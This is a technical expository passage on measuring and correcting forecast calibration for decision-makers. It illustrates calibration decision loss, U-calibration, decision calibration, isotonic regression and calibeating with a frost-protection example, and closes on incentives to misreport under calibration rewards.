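Most of the experiments on language models report calibration as the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. But the loss a gap causes depends on who acts on the forecast. Suppose a grower loses 100 if frost hits unprotected crops, and protection costs 20 a night. A grower who trusts the forecast will pay for protection when the stated chance of frost is above 0.20. If the forecast is 0.25 on nights when frost comes 10 percent of the time, the grower pays 20 a night, when doing nothing would cost 10 on average. If the forecast is 0.15 on the same nights, the grower does nothing, so the error causes no loss. But a neighbour who faces the same loss from frost and pays 12 for protection will act on any forecast above 0.12, and so will pay 12 a night instead of losing 10 on average.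 Several newer measures of calibration add up losses like these instead of gaps.

### Why users can trust calibrated forecasts

If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a user who knows nothing else about each case can do no better than best-respond to them, whatever the user's payoffs. Best-responding means choosing the action that would have the lowest expected cost if the forecast were the true probability. For example, frost comes on 30 percent of the nights with a forecast of 0.3, so each action's average cost over those nights equals its expected cost at a probability of 0.3. The best response therefore has the lowest average cost on those nights. The same argument works for every other forecast, so no rule for turning forecasts into actions has a lower average cost.

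Conversely, any miscalibration hurts some user. If the event happens with frequency q when the forecast is r, a user with a threshold between q and r takes the more expensive action every time the forecast is r. They would have saved money by correcting that one forecast and trusting the rest. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves the same point with a single user whose payoff is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Any miscalibration lowers this user's payoff by exactly the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies.

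The guarantee covers only users who rely on the forecast alone. Suppose a district forecast gives every orchard a 15 percent chance of frost. Half the orchards are on the valley floor, where frost comes 25 percent of the time, and half are on the slopes, where it comes 5 percent of the time. The forecast is calibrated, but a grower on the valley floor who trusts it loses an average of 25 a night instead of paying 20 for protection. *Multicalibration*, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many such groups.

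### The cost of trusting a miscalibrated forecast

For a single decision, the loss from miscalibration is the user's loss from trusting the forecasts minus their loss under the best rule based on the same forecasts. Gopalan and Hu show that the best rule is to replace each forecast with the observed frequency and then choose the best action for that frequency. For the grower who hears 0.25 when the frequency is 0.1, the loss from miscalibration is 20 − 10 = 10 a night.

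In 2024, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed measuring the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, which they called *calibration decision loss*. Without the limit on payoffs, doubling the stakes would double the loss. If a forecaster always says 0.25 and frost comes 10 percent of the time, the worst-affected user has a threshold just below 0.25 and loses about three times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. This user earns 0.7 on average by trusting the forecasts but could earn 0.9, so the calibration decision loss is 0.2.

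Calibration decision loss is never more than twice the expected calibration error and never less than its square. Two forecasters with the same expected calibration error of 0.05 can be near opposite ends of that range. The first always gives a probability of 0.5 to events that happen 55 percent of the time. A user who earns 1 for each correct guess then has no reason to prefer either answer, and if they always guess "no", they are right 45 percent of the time instead of 55, an average loss of 0.10 per guess. The second forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high. No user loses more than about 0.0026, because few forecasts fall just above any one threshold at which a user changes their decision, and a wrong decision near the threshold loses little.

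Calibration decision loss is also easier to keep low than expected calibration error. When a forecaster makes T forecasts one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes, Hu and Wu's algorithm keeps the total calibration decision loss to the order of √T log T, whereas no algorithm can guarantee a total expected calibration error below the order of T^0.54.

*U-calibration*, which Kleinberg, Leme, Schneider and Teng introduced in 2023, sets a lower standard. As Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, define it, the error is the most that any user loses by trusting the forecasts instead of receiving one fixed forecast every time, chosen with hindsight. Calibration decision loss compares the same user with someone who can correct each forecast separately. The two can give very different results, as in this record of 100 nights:

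| Forecast | Nights | Nights with frost | Cost to a trusting grower | Cost after correcting each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 4 | 800 | 400 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 400 | 400 |
| All | 100 | 18 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

With a fixed forecast of 0.18, the base rate, the grower would never protect and would pay 1,800. Trusting the forecasts costs less, and it is at least as good as a fixed forecast at every threshold, so the U-calibration error is zero. The grower still loses 4 a night because of the 0.25 forecasts. A low U-calibration error therefore means that users would gain little by ignoring the forecasts, but they might still gain a lot by correcting them.

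### Calibration for a chosen family of decisions

Full calibration is hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. A model that divides probability among seven skin conditions can make 8,008 different forecasts even if it states every probability in tenths, and an auditor would need many cases of each. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker requirement that still protects the people who use the model.

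A predictor is *decision calibrated* for a family of decisions if the average loss that users calculate from the forecasts equals the average loss they actually incur. This has to hold whether they follow their own best responses or those of any other user in the family. So no user would do better by using another's decision rule, and all users know in advance how much they will lose on average. The advance estimate matters to a hospital, for example, because it may never find out what happened to some of its patients.

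For the grower alone, decision calibration requires only that the average forecast match the frequency of frost on nights with forecasts above 0.2, and likewise on nights with forecasts below 0.2. Suppose the forecaster says 0.3 on nights when frost comes half the time, and 0.5 on an equal number of nights when it comes 30 percent of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency of frost are both 0.4, and the grower rightly protects on all these nights. But a user who pays 40 for protection goes without it on the nights when frost is more likely and buys it on the others, at an average cost of 45. Reversing those choices would lower the average to 35.

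If the event is yes-or-no and the family includes every user with two actions, decision calibration is as strict as full calibration, because comparing users with neighbouring thresholds isolates the forecasts between those thresholds. For events with more outcomes, Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions, whereas full calibration can require exponentially more data as outcomes are added.

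Many developers check only whether a classifier's top choice is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Zhao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either name an outcome, with every mistake equally bad, or say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. This check gives no assurance to a doctor for whom missing a cancer is much worse than treating a harmless mole.

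Their algorithm corrects an existing predictor:

1. It searches for the way of dividing the forecasts among the actions that produces the largest gaps between average forecasts and average outcomes.
2. For each action, it shifts the forecasts in that group by the group's average gap.
3. It repeats these steps until no division produces a gap above a chosen tolerance.

With K actions and a tolerance of ε, the number of rounds is at most on the order of K/ε². Each correction reduces the squared error, so improving calibration does not make the forecasts less accurate. In practice, the search uses gradual boundaries between actions, for the same reason decision-focused learning smooths its decisions.

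Zhao and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on image classifiers that are now dated. One network identified seven skin conditions with about 90 percent accuracy. In a simulation, a hospital that used the network's probabilities to decide whom to treat usually lost much more than expected. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated decisions with three possible actions each, the method narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses more than a standard alternative did, but reduced actual losses only slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. The experiments therefore support the method mainly as a way to predict the losses from decisions, and only weakly as a way to reduce them.

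### What a finite record can show

A buyer who wants to know a predictor's calibration decision loss has to estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite number of cases is enough in general, even for a rough estimate.

Suppose a model gives a slightly different probability each time, such as 0.50013 and then 0.49988, and the event happens half the time. If the tiny differences are meaningless, the forecasts are nearly calibrated. But if the differences perfectly encode the outcomes, someone who knew the code could make perfect decisions, and the calibration decision loss would be large. Because no forecast repeats, nobody can tell from the record which is the case.

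The solution is to compare the trusting user only with people who correct the forecasts in a simple way. It is enough to allow only *monotone* corrections, which never reverse the order of two forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues show that requiring smooth corrections, which change similar forecasts by similar amounts, is not enough, because a smooth correction can still exploit the code by moving forecasts near 0.5 very slightly to either side of a user's threshold. The loss relative to the best monotone correction can be estimated efficiently, and halving the error takes about four times as much data.

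This helps explain why *isotonic regression*, a popular recalibration method, works well. It starts with the observed frequency for each forecast and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 occur equally often, and frost follows them with frequencies of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20. The method merges the last two groups, and the corrected forecasts are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one such correction is about as good for every user as the best monotone correction chosen for that user alone. They prove similar guarantees for a method that sorts forecasts into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin.

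Isotonic regression cannot recover information from forecasts that are in the wrong order. The perverse forecaster described earlier said 51 percent before every dry day and 49 percent before every rainy one. Isotonic regression would change all of these forecasts to 50 percent, which would stop them from harming users who trust them but discard information that predicts rain perfectly.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

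Users often have to act on forecasts they know are only partly calibrated. Suppose that on half the nights when the grower protects, the forecast is 0.25 and the frost frequency is 0.10, and on the other half the forecast is 0.40 and the frequency is 0.55. The forecasts and the frequencies both average 0.325, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for the grower. Trusting them costs 20 a night, while a grower who knew the frequencies would not protect on the 0.25 nights and would pay 15 a night on average.

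The grower can't find that better rule from the guarantee alone, because the same guarantee would hold if the 0.25 nights were the dangerous ones. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, formalize this problem by looking for the decision rule with the best average payoff under the worst frequencies that a given guarantee allows. Once forecasts are decision calibrated for a user, that rule is to trust the forecasts. A single predictor can satisfy this condition for many users at once.

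If the guarantee is weaker, the user should follow a robust rule: work out the worst frequencies the guarantee allows and choose the best action for those. For example, a forecaster may have checked only that the average is right within each of several bins. If forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.18, the robust rule treats a forecast of 0.25 as 0.18, and the grower does nothing. If only the overall average is right, the rule ignores individual forecasts and uses the base rate, which can waste a lot of information.

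Kiyani and colleagues tested a robust decision rule that relies on a property many models acquire in ordinary training. If a network's last layer is linear and training minimizes squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. They simulated staffing a bike-sharing scheme and investing in Californian housing, with three possible actions in each. The table shows average payoffs on ordinary test data and on data altered to give the lowest payoffs this property allows to someone who trusts the model.

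| | Trust the model | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing, worst case for trust | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for trust | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The robust rule does slightly worse in ordinary conditions but protects against bad ones. If the ordinary and bad cases were the only two possibilities, the rule would do better on average only if the bad case had a probability above about 37 percent for bikes and 45 percent for housing. The altered data show how bad things could get, but not how often they do.

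### Calibeating

Forecasts can also be corrected in real time, without any assumption about how the weather behaves. In 2023, Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart introduced *calibeating*, in which a new forecaster sorts cases as well as an existing one but without its miscalibration. In the simplest version, the new forecaster takes the old one's latest forecast and reports how often the event followed that same forecast in the past. Applied to the alarmist's forecasts in the valley, this would lower the Brier score from 0.112 towards 0.068, the informed forecaster's score.

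In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) ask whether such guarantees hold for every bounded proper score, and so for every user with bounded payoffs. They hold for calibration, meaning that if the squared gaps between forecasts and frequencies shrink to zero, so does every user's loss from trusting the forecasts. They may not hold for calibeating. In the paper's example, two forecasters are perfectly calibrated over ten days, and the event happens on five of those days. The last two columns give the average daily cost to users who would lose 100 if the event happened while they were unprotected.

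| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Protection costs 20 | Protection costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2 on five days, 0.8 on five | 0.16 | 20 | 35 |
| New | 0 on two days, 0.5 on six, 1 on two | 0.15 | 16 | 40 |

The new forecaster has the better Brier score and would save the grower money, but it is worse for users who pay 50 for protection. It also has a slightly worse spherical score.

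*Complete calibeating* removes this problem by requiring the new forecasts to be calibrated within every combination of old and new forecasts. The new forecaster in the table fails this test. Among the days it forecast 0.5, the event happened on all three with an old forecast of 0.8 and on none of the three with an old forecast of 0.2. Foster and Hart prove that new forecasts pass the test if and only if every user with bounded payoffs can trust them and gains nothing by also consulting the old ones.

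Simply reporting past frequencies does not provide these guarantees for decisions that switch abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the event happens every second day, starting with a day when it does not. The running frequency is then always 0.5 or a little less. A user who acts at 0.5 or above is wrong every day, while one who never acts is wrong only half the time. Foster and Hart achieve complete calibeating with forecasts that include a small random element, so no such pattern can stay synchronized with them.

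### When calibration is the reward

All these measures help audit forecasts, but using them as rewards can distort the forecasts. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often get a better calibration score by misstating them.

A forecaster can appear better calibrated by misreporting probabilities to make up for earlier bad luck. Qiao and Zhao describe a sequence of coin flips followed by an equal number of certain events, say 100 of each. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for every flip, and chance typically leaves the number of heads about 5 away from the expected 50. A strategic forecaster says 0.625 for every flip, which predicts about 12.5 heads too many, and keeps saying 0.625 when the certain events begin. Each certain event is then underestimated by 0.375, so after about 33 of them the errors cancel and the forecaster can switch to 1. The 0.625 forecasts now look almost perfectly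 calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, still favors the honest forecaster, with an average of 0.125 against about 0.156 for the strategic one.

Forecasters can also gain by exaggerating their uncertainty. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the rest, but the forecaster says 0.4 and 0.6. A user who can pay 30 to avoid a loss of 100 then buys protection every day, although honest forecasts would have reduced their average daily cost to 25. U-calibration does not penalize the exaggeration, because a fixed forecast would also have cost the user 30 a day. It does penalize honest forecasts if, by chance, the event happens on slightly more than 20 percent of the 0.2 days or slightly less than 80 percent of the 0.8 days. If it happens on 22 percent of the 0.2 days, for example, a user who pays 21 for protection would have done better with a fixed forecast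 that led them to protect every day.

Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can avoid such incentives entirely if it both protects every user and gives a low error to someone who forecasts 0.5 for fair coins. In their proof, the true probabilities are all extremely close to 0.5. The probability rises slightly after each day the event happens and falls slightly after each day it doesn't. These steps shrink so quickly that, in hindsight, some threshold has every honest forecast on the wrong side, so a user with that threshold would have been wrong every day. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would have avoided this problem.

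Such sequences require extraordinary precision, and a little random variation in the true probabilities disrupts them. When the probabilities vary in this way, Qiao and Zhao's own measure, *subsampled step calibration*, greatly weakens the incentive to misreport. For each threshold, it adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts over all cases with forecasts at or below that threshold, then takes the largest total. It averages this result over random subsets of the record. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve, plus a small additional term.

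A strictly proper score does better than that, because any misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score. It also penalizes the adviser who merged safe and risky nights to sell more frost protection, even though the adviser's forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A client should therefore pay forecasters by a proper score and use calibration measures to decide how much to trust them.

### Correcting the forecast or the decision rule

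These results suggest two ways to combine good decisions with readable probabilities. A developer can train a model on decision loss and recalibrate its output afterwards, or train it for accuracy and fit the decision rule separately.

Recalibration works well if decision training has changed only the number given to each group of cases. The alarmist's 0.8 and 0.15 become 0.4 and 0.025, and no information is lost. Recalibration fails if training has merged groups that other users need to tell apart. Suppose a model trained for the grower forecasts 0.9 on every night with a risk above 0.2, and half of these nights have a risk of 0.25 and half 0.55. Recalibration changes the 0.9 to 0.4. A user who pays 50 for protection will then never protect on those nights, at an average cost of 40, although separate forecasts would have reduced it to 37.5. Recalibration cannot restore the distinction because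 it changes every 0.9 to the same number. Keeping some weight on accuracy during training makes such merging less likely.

Recalibration can also undo the benefit of decision training. A model trained on the results of the distrustful grower, who protects the crop only when the forecast probability is above 0.4, may learn to exaggerate moderate risks. If the developer corrects the exaggeration and the grower keeps the same threshold, the grower will leave the crop unprotected on nights when protecting it would have been cheaper than risking its loss. The developer can avoid this by sending the original output to the decision procedure and the recalibrated output to everyone else.

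Fitting the decision rule separately from the forecast works well when the forecast has many users. Each user keeps a record of forecasts and outcomes and chooses the cut-off that would have led to the smallest losses. For example, the grower could follow the timid forecaster by protecting whenever the forecast is above 0.1. This fails if the forecast lacks information needed for the decision. In the maternal health trial, the two-stage model missed most of the mothers on the ideal call list, and no choice of cut-off would have improved its ranking.

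A fitted rule can also become outdated when the forecaster improves. If the timid forecaster starts giving accurate probabilities and the grower keeps the trigger at 0.1, the grower will pay 20 for protection on nights when the expected loss is only 15.

Either approach needs enough data near the user's threshold. Suppose the true frequency of frost after a forecast is 0.25, and the record contains 20 such nights. The observed frequency will be below 0.2 about 23 percent of the time, and the grower will then wrongly stop protecting after that forecast. Merging similar forecasts makes the estimates more reliable, but it may combine nights that call for different actions.
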